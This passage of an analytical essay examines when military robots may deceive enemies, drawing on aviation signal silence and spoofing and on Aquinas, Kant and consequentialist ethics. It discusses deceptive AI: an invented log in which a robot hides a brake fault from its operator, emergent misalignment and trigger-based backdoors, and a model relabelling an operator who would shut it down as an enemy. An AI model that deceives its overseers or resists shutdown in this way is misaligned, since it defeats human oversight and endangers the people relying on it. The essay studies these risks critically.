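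US planners already keep part of this record. The Army numbers every planned deception event and schedules what will happen, when, where and under whose control. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want each use of deception assets on computer networks "tracked, recorded, and deconflicted" with ordinary operations. Landsborough and colleagues also consider it important to track deceptions and the events that trigger them, so that different deceptions can work together. A robot's log could use the Army's event numbers.

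| Time | Asker | What the robot's records held | What it replied | Authority for a false reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:40 | Operator | Brake sensor has failed | "All systems normal" | None |
| 23:10 | Friendly soldier | Battalion is north of the river | "I can't discuss that" | Not needed |
| 02:14 | Enemy officer | Battalion is north of the river | "South of the river" | Event 7 |

In this invented log, the reply to the enemy officer is a lie that a human approved. The reply to the friendly soldier withholds information but isn't false. The reply to the operator contradicts the robot's records and has no event number, so a simple program could flag it without determining why the robot gave it.

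The log protects other machines too. If the robot's false position entered the army's shared map, route planners and targeting software might treat it as correct. A label that marks the position as false, and that only the robot's own side can read, would prevent this.

The component that composes the robot's answers shouldn't also write the log, since some agents in *Trilemma* explained away their own false claims. A separate program could copy the sensor readings, database entries and spoken words directly into the log and give each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If the robot regularly sent the latest code to headquarters, anyone who later rewrote an old entry would produce codes that didn't match the ones already sent.

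A captor would also want a complete log. The robot can encrypt each entry with a public key, while the private key needed to read it stays at headquarters. If the robot is designed to wipe its memory on capture, it has to send copies of the entries home first, and those transmissions may reveal its location. An army may delay the transmissions and accept losing the last few entries. But it can't have the robot send a false version home in case the enemy is listening, because then nobody would have a true one.

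### Hiding a fault from the operator

Deception about the brake sensor in the log is a different kind from the false position, because it concerns the robot itself. Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* divides robot deception into three kinds, according to what the signal is about. In external state deception, the robot misleads people about the world, such as the battalion's position. In superficial state deception, it suggests that it has a capacity or inner state it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals one it has.

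Danaher thinks external state deception raises no special problem for robots. In his view, a robot may tell a particular lie if and only if a human may tell it. The false answer to the enemy officer would then be just as permissible as the same answer from a captured private.

He also argues that superficial state deception usually isn't deception. Critics say a robot that acts affectionately is faking a feeling, but Danaher replies that we can't inspect anyone's feelings directly. We judge other people by their behaviour, so consistent behaviour is the best evidence of a robot's inner states too. A signal becomes deceptive when other evidence contradicts it. For example, someone can test whether a robot with painted eyes can see by checking whether it follows him around the room. A similar check would reveal that a gun on the supply robot was a dummy.

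Hidden state deception worries him most. His example is a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) describe a similar robot that closes its eyes but watches through cameras elsewhere on its body. People relax because a human who looked away would have stopped watching.

Danaher calls this betrayal when it undermines a close relationship. He takes his account of betrayal from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who distinguishes thin relations, such as buying something from a stranger, from thick ones, such as family and friendship. Thick relations are held together by a shared history and a sense of belonging, and they carry duties of loyalty that the benefits of a lie don't automatically override. Betrayal gives a person reason to rethink what the relationship meant. Danaher argues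 that a companion robot, which its makers sell as a friend and which shares years of someone's life, can enter a thick relation with that person. If it then secretly works against that person's interests, it betrays them.

The supply robot's "All systems normal" meets Danaher's definition of robot deception because it violates what people normally expect of such signals and serves some further end. Perhaps the robot's training rewarded completed deliveries, and a reported fault would have kept it in the depot. Danaher's categories overlap here. The message hides a fault, which makes it hidden state deception, and falsely indicates that the robot has working safety equipment, which makes it superficial state deception. It is deceptive under either category because the sensor's failure contradicts it.

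It is less clear whether the robot has betrayed its operator. A sergeant who supervises a delivery vehicle through a tablet has a fairly thin relationship with it, much like those Danaher describes with a self-driving car or a robot that makes coffee. A crew that has worked with the same bomb-disposal robot for a year might feel a stronger bond. But the duty to report a brake fault can't depend on that bond, because a replacement operator on her first night needs the truth just as much as the crew does.

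Danaher mentions an alternative that suits the army better. The law imposes special duties of loyalty on fiduciaries, such as lawyers and trustees, whose clients depend on them and often can't check their work. He suggests that robots in such roles, or the people who make and control them, could have similar duties. These duties now apply to only a few professions, so lawmakers or armies would have to extend them. For the supply robot, the manufacturer and the army could have this duty, which is more practical than expecting loyalty from the robot. They would owe it to every operator from her first shift.

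It also points to the right people to question. Danaher recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals really serve. If the army pays a contractor for every hour the robot is available, the contractor profits from a hidden fault, even if no one there meant to hide it. The signals might also serve the army itself, if a commander had the display altered so that nervous operators would keep the robots running.

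His account does allow loyal deception. He expects people to want robots that will sometimes deceive outsiders on their behalf, as a father might cover for his son. A robot that misleads the patrol and reports truthfully to its operator fits that pattern. The engineering question is whether anyone can build a robot that reliably follows it.

### Will a machine that deceives enemies also deceive its own side?

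A robot may learn more from training than its designers intend. Suppose engineers reward a robot whenever its false statements stop someone from interfering with a delivery. In training, the person interfering is always an enemy. The robot might learn to mislead the enemy, or to mislead whoever is in the way. Both lessons earn the same reward in training, but a robot that had learned the second would also mislead an operator who tried to stop it.

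The 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment* bears on this worry. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same code but the users had asked for flawed code for a computer security class. The harmful answers therefore seem to have come from training the model to betray users, rather than from training it to write flawed code.

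This is evidence that training a model in one narrow kind of deception can change how it behaves elsewhere. But in those examples, the model deceived the person it was supposed to help. A military robot would learn to deceive that person's enemy, which is more like the security class, where everyone on the user's side knows what the model is doing. To test this directly, researchers could train one copy of a model to deceive enemies, leave another copy unchanged, and compare how often each lies to its operator about faults and mistakes.

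Instructions may matter as well as training, since orders to keep a secret probably made the agents in *Trilemma* more likely to mislead their colleagues.

### Separate permissions for separate audiences

People often deceive one audience while telling another the truth. A poker player who bluffs his opponents can still tell his wife how much he lost. Engineers could try to build the same separation into a robot by giving it different permissions for different audiences. It might deceive the enemy with approved stories, refuse to answer strangers and friendly personnel without clearance, and report truthfully to its operator, commander and investigators.

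The safest version keeps the deception out of the language model. Landsborough and colleagues describe software decoys that deceive only when someone misuses an interface or breaks a set condition. They also describe a wrapper, an outer program that can add deception to existing software without changing it. If the supply robot were captured, a wrapper could replace its refusal with the division's approved story. The language model would never have been trained to lie, so it would have no learned habit of lying that could carry over to its operator.

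This works only if the robot can tell who is speaking. An enemy may have a captured radio with valid codes, and a friendly soldier may have lost his. If the wrapper mistakes the soldier for an enemy, it will send him the wrong way, so it should refuse to answer anyone it can't identify. The false answer must also reach only the person it was meant for, which is difficult on an open radio channel or when an allied gunner can overhear.

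The robot also must not be able to decide for itself who counts as an enemy. A model with that power could reclassify an operator who was about to switch it off as an enemy. The list of principals should therefore be kept outside the model and controlled by people, with their changes recorded in the log.

Testing becomes harder if the permissions are trained into the model instead. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote flawed code only when the request contained a particular trigger. On unrelated questions, it misbehaved often with the trigger and almost never without it. This suggests that training can confine bad behaviour to one context, as the army wants. But a robot could then pass every test its operators gave it and still behave badly whenever something resembled the trigger. Testers would have to question the robot while posing as enemies, friends, and people whose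 status was unclear.

A wrapper avoids that problem but deceives less convincingly. The U.S. Army wants a deception story that the enemy can check through several sources and that fits what he already knows. The enemy may see through a fixed sentence about the river by asking a follow-up question, whereas a model trained to deceive could improvise supporting details. But an army that used such a model would have to find out whether it had ever lied to its operator.

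## What does military concealment cost civilians who rely on the same signals?

Military concealment can leave civilians without warning of a collision or knowledge of where they are. Pilots and ships' crews rely on radio signals that anyone can receive, so an armed force that withholds or falsifies those signals to fool an enemy also misleads everyone else nearby. In January 2025, a US Army helicopter that wasn't broadcasting its position collided with an airliner near Washington. Around several war zones, false satellite-navigation signals give aircraft and ships the wrong position. Neither case involves a robot that decides what to reveal, but in both, people lost accurate position information they depended on.

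### Why military aircraft may go silent

In most US airspace under air traffic control, aircraft must carry a transmitter called ADS-B Out (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast). Every second, it sends the aircraft's location, altitude and speed to ground stations and other aircraft. A separate receiver, ADS-B In, shows pilots the traffic around them, but US rules don't require it.

The broadcasts are mostly unencrypted, so anyone, including an enemy, can see a military flight on tracking apps such as FlightAware. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) traces the military exemption to a 2018 agreement between the Federal Aviation Administration and the Pentagon. Congress then wrote it into the defence act for fiscal 2019.

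Switching off the transmitter withholds information rather than falsifying it, because the transmitter sends no false signal. Controllers can still see a helicopter if its ordinary radar transponder is working, according to the *Overview of Helicopter Operations* (2026) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates civil aviation accidents. The exemption mainly keeps information from the public and other pilots.

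### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk on a training flight was following the Potomac River south past Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. An airliner from Wichita was turning to land there. The two aircraft collided about 278 feet above sea level, killing all 67 people on board.

The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B because its transponder had incorrect internal settings, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The settings had probably been wrong since the Army installed the unit in April 2023, and the check after installation missed the problem. A broken solder joint also made the transponder send the wrong aircraft address. KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* attributes the missing broadcast to security concerns. The rules did allow the crew to fly without broadcasting,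 but the transponder's control was in the "on" position.

The exemption may have helped to hide the fault. If an aircraft normally has to broadcast, controllers and mechanics can tell from its silence that something is wrong, but they have less reason to check one that is allowed to fly silently. Inspectors later found incorrect settings on several other helicopters in the same battalion.

The NTSB gave the helicopter's missing ADS-B broadcast little weight. The airliner had no ADS-B In, so its pilots could not have received it, and the controller would have learned nothing new from it. Thurber (2025) reports in *ADS-B Issues Didn't Hamper ATC in DCA Midair Collision* that the helicopter's ordinary transponder signal continued until the impact. The airliner's older collision-warning system did alert its pilots to traffic about 19 seconds before the crash, but it gives no instructions to climb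 or descend so close to the ground, and the airline trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone.

The NTSB's main finding was that the FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, failed to review it properly and ignored warnings about the risk. It also blamed the air traffic system for relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners that night. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the controller had 12 aircraft on his frequency about 90 seconds before the crash. The helicopter was above the route's 200-foot limit, probably because its altimeter read about 100 feet too low, and the Army hadn't made sure its pilots knew about such errors.

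A mistaken statement seems to have done more harm than the missing broadcast. When the controller pointed out the airliner, the helicopter's instructor pilot almost immediately said he had it in sight. The NTSB concluded that he hadn't positively identified it and was probably looking at another aircraft among several distant lights. The controller relied on his answer and turned to other traffic.

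The helicopter crew had also missed part of the controller's message. He said the airliner was "circling" to runway 33, which meant it would cross their path, but the crew didn't hear that word because of poor reception. The rest sounded like a complete message, so they had no reason to ask him to repeat it.

### Would a broadcast have helped a better-equipped airliner?

The NTSB's finding about the missing broadcast depends on the airliner's equipment. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree on ADS-B In requirement* (2026) reports that, in the board's modelling, a system using ADS-B could have warned the airliner's pilots 59 and 35 seconds before the collision. But Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* notes that pilots can see other traffic this way only if that traffic is also using the system. A helicopter that isn't broadcasting could therefore matter much more to an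 airliner with a receiver than to one without.

An earlier collision between two small civilian planes, a Cirrus and a Cessna, supports this. The Cirrus had equipment that could warn its pilot of nearby traffic, but no warning came, probably because the Cessna's transponder was off or on standby. The NTSB concluded that a working transponder would probably have prevented the collision.

A receiver's warning also has to reach the pilots. The Army crew had tablets that could have alerted them to the airliner 48 seconds before the collision, but pilots in their unit didn't usually watch the tablets while flying low on these routes, and their helmets couldn't play the tablets' audio alerts. Senator Ted Cruz has said that having both ADS-B In and ADS-B Out would have saved all 67 lives. He may be right, but the investigators' evidence doesn't make it certain.

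### The unfinished law

The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. It would require aircraft in busy airspace to have ADS-B In and repeal the 2018–19 military exemption, so the FAA could excuse only "sensitive government missions". CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* reports that the Pentagon then withdrew its support. In February 2026 the House voted 264 to 133 in favour, one vote short of the two-thirds needed under a fast-track procedure.

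The House later passed its own bill, the ALERT Act. It would require military crews to broadcast on non-sensitive missions, but it gives the FAA more discretion over equipment and allows more exceptions for operational security. The NTSB said the bill would not fully implement its recommendations. The board also wants all military aircraft to carry ADS-B In wherever the FAA requires any aircraft to broadcast.

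The Army's own investigation, which became public in October 2026, recommended broadcasting around Washington and in the airspace of the busiest airports. On 17 November, House and Senate negotiators announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft that already have to broadcast. The Armed Services committees were still negotiating the military rules, according to *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026). Congress returned from Thanksgiving with few working days left, and it will have to start again in 2027 if it doesn't pass a bill before the session ends.

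The military rules will affect how far pilots can trust the new receivers. If civilian aircraft must carry the receivers while many military flights remain exempt, pilots will have a better display and more reason to rely on it, but it will still not show some aircraft.

### A missing position and a false one

Satellite navigation systems such as GPS use weak radio signals from satellites to calculate a receiver's position. Jamming drowns out those signals with noise on the same frequencies, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing sends imitation signals that make the receiver calculate the wrong position. Jamming isn't quite withholding in the sense used here, because the jammer blocks someone else's information instead of keeping back their own, but it similarly leaves the person using the receiver without a position.

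Jamming usually causes aircraft to lose navigation data. In November 2026, seven aircraft bound for Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport reported GPS problems, and all landed safely using other systems, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). That month, a Finnair flight approaching Kuopio, in Finland, had to climb away and land from another direction, according to Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026). Katola also cites an analyst who traced interference over Stockholm to a ship in the Baltic. If he is right, the ship was disrupting other people's navigation while withholding its own position by switching off its tracker.

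Jamming is just as obvious on a ship. Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026) reports that cargo ship captain Jens Nielsen lost reliable GPS for a full day between Gdańsk and Gotland. His autopilot stopped, so someone had to steer by hand with a magnetic compass, which was less precise. Some channels in the area are marked only electronically.

Spoofing is harder to notice because the equipment appears to be working. The electronic chart still shows the ship, but in the wrong place. False positions can also enter AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their identity and position. Another vessel may then seem to be on a collision course when it is miles away. A crew that turns to avoid it in a narrow channel could run aground. The Swedish Maritime Administration advises ships in the Baltic to have at least two independent ways of finding their position, such as radar and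 visible landmarks.

Pilots don't always know when someone is spoofing their receivers, and they may drift off course for some time before correcting, according to *Valuing Diffuse Global Public Goods from Satellite Constellations* (2025). In one spoofing method, called meaconing, an attacker records real satellite signals and rebroadcasts them after a delay. A receiver can then calculate the wrong position without detecting anything unusual in the signal, according to *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025).

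Some spoofing is easier to spot because it makes an aircraft's reported position jump faster than any aircraft can fly. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) looks for these jumps. The method works because ADS-B usually broadcasts whatever position the aircraft's satellite receiver calculates. A spoofed aircraft can therefore pass its false position on to every pilot and controller who relies on the broadcast, although nobody on board intends to mislead them.

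The effects can also outlast the false signal. Slides from a September 2026 workshop of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, analyse 397 transatlantic flights after spoofing over the Black Sea and report a persistent effect on their navigation (ICAO 2026). An aircraft can therefore still have navigation problems in airspace where nobody is interfering with GPS.

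### How often it happens

Latvia's air navigation service recorded 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *GPS-помех над Латвией стало меньше, но проблема не исчезла* (2026). The service thinks the rise is probably linked to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the first ten months of 2026, the service counted 848 cases, nearly 28% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Latvia's civil aviation agency says flights remain safe because aircraft don't depend on GPS alone.

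The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, when an aircraft is near the ground and its pilots are busy. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which cites Aviation Week for these figures, adds an estimate that the true number may be 50 times higher, or around 300,000.

The ICAO slides suggest that the reported figures are too low because pilots report few of the cases that monitoring detects. In May 2026, monitoring detected 3,505 cases of jamming and 459 of spoofing, while pilots filed 243 reports. Over six months, pilots reported between 2.6% and 8.1% of the cases detected. Some may not have noticed the interference, and others may have stopped reporting something they now meet on most flights. The slides don't separate pilots' reports of jamming from those of spoofing, so they can't show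 how much more often spoofing goes unnoticed.

There is less data on interference at sea. A measuring station on the Danish island of Bornholm recorded 11 cases of jamming and spoofing in 2024, 16 in 2025, and 30 in 2026 by the time Dagens PS published its article. One station's counts can show that interference is rising nearby, but not how many ships it affects.

Interference distracts crews even when they recognise it. EASA's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) warns that pilots under stress may focus on the technical fault and lose sight of the wider situation. An obvious loss of signal is therefore still dangerous on a difficult approach.

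### When a missing signal gives a warning

A missing signal warns people only if they expected to receive it. A ship's captain expects a position from his GPS every second, so he knows at once when it stops. But a pilot doesn't know how many aircraft should appear on his traffic display, so if a nearby aircraft isn't broadcasting, the display gives him no sign that it's there.

| What goes wrong | What the user sees | What could reveal it |
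|---|---|---|
| Jamming | No position | The loss itself |
| Spoofing | A normal-looking but wrong position | A sudden jump, or a conflict with radar, compass or landmarks |
| A nearby aircraft doesn't broadcast | Apparently empty sky | A controller, another warning system or the pilot's own eyes |

Silence can be as hard to detect as a falsehood. If a pilot believes his display shows every aircraft, he will conclude that the sky is empty when a nearby aircraft isn't broadcasting. Silence is safer when people can tell that information is missing. A pilot who knows that military aircraft nearby may not be broadcasting can look more carefully or ask the controller, but a false position on his screen gives him no reason to do either, and rechecking the screen won't reveal the error.

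### Uncrewed craft in shared airspace and waters

These problems will matter more as armed forces buy more uncrewed craft. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Trump administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production. By late November the bill containing that request had little chance of passing, but the Senate's ordinary defence spending bill included $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them.

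Suppose a small uncrewed aircraft also brings supplies to the battalion north of the river, and its route crosses a civilian flight path. If it broadcasts its position, anyone with a tracking app can follow it to the wood, but if it doesn't, an airliner's display won't show it. The Washington collision happened even though both aircraft had pilots who could look outside. The supply aircraft has no pilot on board, so it would need sensors to detect other aircraft and software to keep clear of them, or an operator who can do both. Otherwise, avoiding a collision is left entirely to people who don't know it is there.

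The army could reduce the danger without publishing the route. It could tell controllers where the aircraft is so they can keep other traffic away, or reserve a block of airspace large enough to hide the route. It could also warn pilots that military aircraft may fly through an area without broadcasting. A warning issued only when aircraft were flying would reveal their presence, so it would have to be permanent, just as a robot's decision to refuse a question must not depend on the true answer. But pilots may start to ignore a permanent warning, so controllers would still need to keep traffic apart.

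Broadcasting a false position would be worse than withholding one. Misleading an enemy about a military aircraft's location can be a lawful ruse, but ADS-B signals from aircraft and AIS signals from ships reach every receiver in range. An airliner could turn away from an aircraft that isn't there and towards the real one. A ferry relying on a false AIS position could make the same mistake. A robot in shared airspace or waters should therefore never falsify these signals.

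An uncrewed boat can also lose its own position. Nielsen could take the wheel when his GPS failed, but an uncrewed boat needs a second way to navigate, or at least a safe place to stop. If its GPS signal is spoofed, it might steer onto rocks while reporting to its operator and nearby ships that it is in open water. Designers can reduce this risk by having the boat compare its satellite position with radar, compass readings and its last known speed. When these disagree, the boat should report that its position is doubtful instead of broadcasting a precise one.

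The operator also needs to know whether a craft is silent by order or by accident. The Army helicopter's transmitter had probably been silent for 21 months, though its control was still set to "on". The NTSB recommends checking at least once a year that military transponders are transmitting the correct address. An uncrewed craft could run that check before each flight or voyage and record who had authorised any silence, so that nobody would mistake a broken transmitter for one switched off on purpose.

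## Is it morally worse for a robot to lie than to stay silent?

Most moral traditions treat lying as worse than staying silent, but they disagree about whether the difference matters when the listener is an enemy. Some philosophers forbid lies to anyone. Others hold that an enemy has no claim to the truth, or that only the results count. Silence can also be the worse choice, because a robot that doesn't report its failed brakes may do more harm than one that lies to an enemy patrol.

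### Aquinas on ambushes

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas asked whether soldiers fighting a just war may lay ambushes, which work by deceiving the enemy. In New Advent's *Question 40. War*, he distinguishes two ways of deceiving someone. He argues that telling someone something false or breaking a promise to him is always wrong, even in war, but that hiding one's purpose from him is permissible because nobody has to reveal everything he intends.

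Aquinas also considers the objection that laying an ambush violates the Golden Rule, since nobody wants to walk into one. He replies that it would be unreasonable to want other people never to hide anything. The enemy officer who questions the supply robot is hiding his own plans, so he has little reason to complain when the robot won't reveal the battalion's.

In CCEL's *Whether every lie is a sin*, Aquinas says that one may not lie to rescue someone, whatever the danger, though one may prudently hide the truth. He thinks words are natural signs of what a speaker is thinking, so using them to express something else is wrong in itself, even if the lie hurts nobody. By this standard, the robot may refuse to answer but may not falsely say "The battalion is south of the river", even to save the battalion.

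The robot's other tricks are harder to classify. Abraham called his wife his sister, and Augustine says that he hid the truth but did not lie, because she was his half-sister. Aquinas agrees. By the same reasoning, "My last delivery was south of the river" would not be a lie. The wheel tracks leading to the empty wood might be one. In the text published by the Thomistic Institute, Aquinas says that a lie can use any kind of sign, and in *Of Dissimulation And Hypocrisy* he condemns people who use deeds to signify that they are something they are not.

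But the biblical ambush that Aquinas cites to support his view went beyond concealing a plan, because it involved a false sign. At the city of Ai, Joshua's men pretended to be beaten and ran away so that the defenders would chase them and leave the gates open.

Four centuries later, Grotius offers a solution in *What is Lawful in War*. He argues that people who use words, or gestures that stand for words, have an obligation to use them in their ordinary sense, but that marching carries no such obligation. Joshua could therefore move his army in any direction and at any speed, and the defenders were free to interpret this as fear. Grotius also gives the example of besieged Romans who threw loaves of bread into the enemy's camp to hide that they were running out of food.

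Grotius's distinction between false statements and deceptive actions would allow the robot to lay a false trail. The distinction is sound if lying is wrong because it abuses language, but not if lying is wrong because it manipulates the hearer, since false tracks and a false answer both manipulate the officer into searching the same empty wood.

Aquinas's rule also faces the practical objection that an honest robot could get soldiers killed if its refusal to answer gave away the battalion's position. Aquinas accepts that risk, but good design can often remove it. As the database research showed, a robot that never discusses troop positions reveals nothing by refusing, so its makers can't easily claim that they had to let it lie.

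### Kant on lies and future peace

Immanuel Kant's best-known discussion of lying concerns a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Kant was responding to the French writer Benjamin Constant, who held that people owe the truth only to those with a right to it, and that "no one has a right to a truth that harms others" (quoted in Varden, 2016). On this view, an enemy officer who wants to shell a battalion would have no right to the truth.

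Kant rejected this. *The Ethics of Military Deception*, a thesis by US Army major Mattox (1998), quotes his argument that a lie always harms humanity in general, even if it harms no particular person. Contracts and other agreements depend on people being able to rely on declarations, and he thinks a single exception would make the duties they create uncertain.

Kant adds that a liar is responsible for whatever his lie causes. Suppose a man tells the murderer that his friend has left the house. The friend really has slipped out without his knowing, and the murderer meets and kills him in the street. Kant holds the liar responsible for the death.

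This argument fits the supply robot well. If the robot says that the battalion is south of the river and enemy shells then hit the farm there, the army helped to choose the target, which it wouldn't have done if the robot had stayed silent. Critics of Kant can reply that silence has foreseeable results too, and that a planner who checks the map before writing a cover story differs from a man who blurts out a lie at his front door. That defence doesn't cover a lie that the robot invents on the spot, only a story prepared in advance.

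Kant's statements about lying don't all agree. In the robber example described earlier, he says that a false answer to someone who has no right to the truth isn't a lie. But he had a separate reason for opposing deception in war. *Kant's Spies* (Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez, 2025) describes his rule that states at war must not do anything that would make mutual trust impossible in a future peace. His examples include poisoning, assassination and breaking the terms of a surrender, and he condemns the use of spies for similar reasons. In another work, he also rules out a state using its own subjects "merely for spreading false reports".

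His first reason is that without some trust in the enemy, a war can end only when one side has destroyed the other. Dishonest methods also outlast the war and spoil the peace. Finally, a state that uses its subjects this way makes them unfit to be citizens.

The last reason is somewhat weaker when a robot tells the lie, because a robot is not a citizen, though the officer who wrote the lie is. The worry about trust may be stronger. Two armies may later want their robots to arrange a local truce or pass on the positions of the wounded, and each will be less likely to believe the other's robots if they lied during the fighting.

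Espíndola and Rodríguez Ramírez argue that Kant goes too far, because espionage may strengthen trust between nations. A spy might confirm that a rival has kept its promises. False reports are harder to defend this way, since they don't confirm anything.

Kant also holds that a policy is unjust if it can succeed only in secret and if announcing it would turn everyone against it. "Our robots never discuss troop movements" passes this test easily, because the policy can be public while the movements stay secret. "Our robots may lie to their captors" might also pass, even though one would expect an enemy who had read the announcement to stop believing the robots. The Tularosa study suggests that an announced policy of deception can work, although any individual lie would fail if it were announced.

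### The case from consequences

A consequentialist judges an act by its results, so lying is worse than staying silent only if it leads to worse results. Mattox thinks consequentialism is the easiest way to justify military deception, because the accepted kinds can make a war shorter and less bloody. His example of a success is Mincemeat, an Allied ruse in the Second World War. Intelligence officers dressed a corpse as a British courier, gave it false plans for an invasion of Sardinia and left it where the Germans would find it. Hitler, who had expected a landing in Sicily, changed his orders.

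We can try the method on the supply robot with invented numbers. Suppose the enemy can shell only one place. Shelling the northern wood would kill 30 soldiers, and shelling the southern farm would kill 6 civilians. If the robot says nothing, the officer picks between the two at random. If it lies, there is an 80% chance that he believes it and shells the farm. Otherwise he shells the wood.

| What the robot does | Expected soldiers killed | Expected civilians killed | Total |
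|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| Says the battalion is near the farm | 6 | 4.8 | 10.8 |
| Says the battalion is on an empty hill | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Both lies save lives overall, but the first does so by moving some of the danger from soldiers to civilians. Someone who only counts deaths would still choose it over silence, but someone who thinks an army may not protect its soldiers by exposing a farmer would not. The lie about the hill avoids this problem, so which false location the robot gives matters as much as whether it lies.

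The advantage also depends on whether the officer believes the robot. If he believes the lie about the farm only half the time, the expected deaths are the same as if the robot had stayed silent, and if he believes it less often, the lie leads to more expected deaths than silence. Each lie the enemy discovers makes the next one less likely to work, and may lead him to doubt true statements as well, including an offer to surrender.

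Mattox also gives an example of a deception that backfired. Germany built decoy storage sites for its V-2 rockets in occupied France. The Allies captured a map of the sites west of the Seine that numbered the decoys from 15 to 20. They inferred that there were 14 more decoys to the east, assumed the same ratio of real sites to decoys on both sides of the river, and estimated the planned rate of fire with 88% accuracy.

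Critics of consequentialism say that an act can wrong someone even if its overall results are good. Mattox defends military deception but concedes that it is hard to see how it treats its victims as ends in themselves, as Kant requires. He finds more support in the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several basic duties that can outweigh one another. On this view, the duty to be truthful still applies in war, but the duty to reduce suffering can override it. Each lie a robot tells would therefore need a good reason, but its silence towards an enemy would not.

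### Whether an enemy has a claim to the truth

Another way to justify the lie is to deny that it wrongs the officer. Grotius defines a lie as a statement that violates the hearer's rights, and he permits deceiving an enemy but not breaking a promise or an oath made to him. On this view, the robot could say "south of the river", but it could not promise safe passage and then lead the patrol into an ambush. Grotius adds that a soldier who chooses not to deceive an enemy shows generosity.

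Mattox bases his own defence on what he calls shared expectations. War is a social practice with rules that both sides know, much like American football. A team that fakes a pass earns praise even from its opponents, because everyone expects such tricks, but a team that scored by throwing the ball through the spectators' stands would earn only scorn. He takes his military example from the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, who discussed a report that an English warship had made distress signals off the French coast and captured the sailors who came to help. The sailors had every reason to expect that a distress signal was real.

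By this reasoning, the enemy officer knows that armies give false positions, so doing so breaks no understanding between the two sides, but a false surrender does. Mattox concludes that lying always involves a breach of faith and acceptable military deception never does, so they are different acts.

But expecting an act doesn't make it right. People on a dangerous street may expect thieves, but theft is still wrong. Mattox admits that in a society where everyone lied, no lie would break faith, which seems to imply that lying could become acceptable if it were common enough. He answers that the duty to deal in good faith is absolute and only the expectations vary. He also concedes that two armies may have different expectations, and compares them to a football team and a rugby team on the same pitch.

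This is a serious problem for robots, because people have had little time to form expectations about them. An officer who every day uses a civilian AI model trained never to lie may trust a captured robot more than he would a captured private. An army that relied on Mattox's argument would have to make sure the enemy knew its robots might lie.

*Are There Moral Limits to Military Deception* (2016) goes further than Mattox. It argues that military deception is limited only by the duty not to harm people who don't intend to harm us, and not by truthfulness. On this view, if the lie about the farm is wrong, it is wrong because it endangers the people who live there, and a silent trick that drew the same shells would be just as bad.

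This view explains why the civilian on the road matters so much. He may walk into the fighting if the robot falsely tells him that the way is clear, or if it says nothing and he takes its silence to mean there is no danger. But the view seems to allow a lie that keeps him safe, such as a false report that floods have closed the road. Someone who values truthfulness for its own sake would object that he is entitled to decide for himself based on true information, or at least without false information.

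Muhammad Iskandar points out that most ethical frameworks for military deception deal with combatants and give little guidance when civilians are involved. He proposes a framework that ranks methods of deception on a ladder of escalation, assesses the harm from each, and applies principles drawn partly from just war theory. A refusal, a misleading truth and a lie might rank differently, but the harm to the civilian would also count.

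### What changes when a machine speaks

According to *Aquinas on the Nature of Lying*, Aquinas held that an assertion requires an act of reason in which the speaker compares a sign with what it signifies. If the supply robot cannot reason in this way, the sin belongs to whoever wrote the sentence or gave the order that produced it.

That may settle who is to blame, but it doesn't help the hearer. In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intended it to, and that the deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society. They were writing about social robots, but the same reasoning applies to the civilian on the road, whose safety doesn't depend on whether the false answer came from a plan or a badly designed program.

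A machine also lacks some of the excuses that people have. A captured private who lies may be afraid for his life, and many people would forgive him even if they thought lying was wrong. A robot has no life to protect and can keep refusing to answer without pain or fear, so only the danger to other people can justify its lie.

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues proposed that society hold AI systems to a stricter standard of truthfulness than people. AI systems may talk to millions of people, so their falsehoods can spread further than one person's. Whether a statement is a lie usually depends on what the speaker intended, which is difficult to establish for a machine. They suggest judging the statement instead, and treating it as a violation if it was unacceptably likely to be false and the system could have been expected to recognise this. The standard concerns what a system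 says, so it allows a system to refuse to answer.

The supply robot could meet this standard and still keep its secret. But Evans and colleagues wanted to protect public trust in AI, and an army can object that an enemy patrol is not the public. They also warn that whoever decides what counts as true could abuse that power, and in wartime that would probably be a government with a strong interest in the answer. Neither point does much to justify letting the robot lie if the same software speaks to both the patrol and the farmer, because the farmer would have no way to know whether he was getting a truthful answer.

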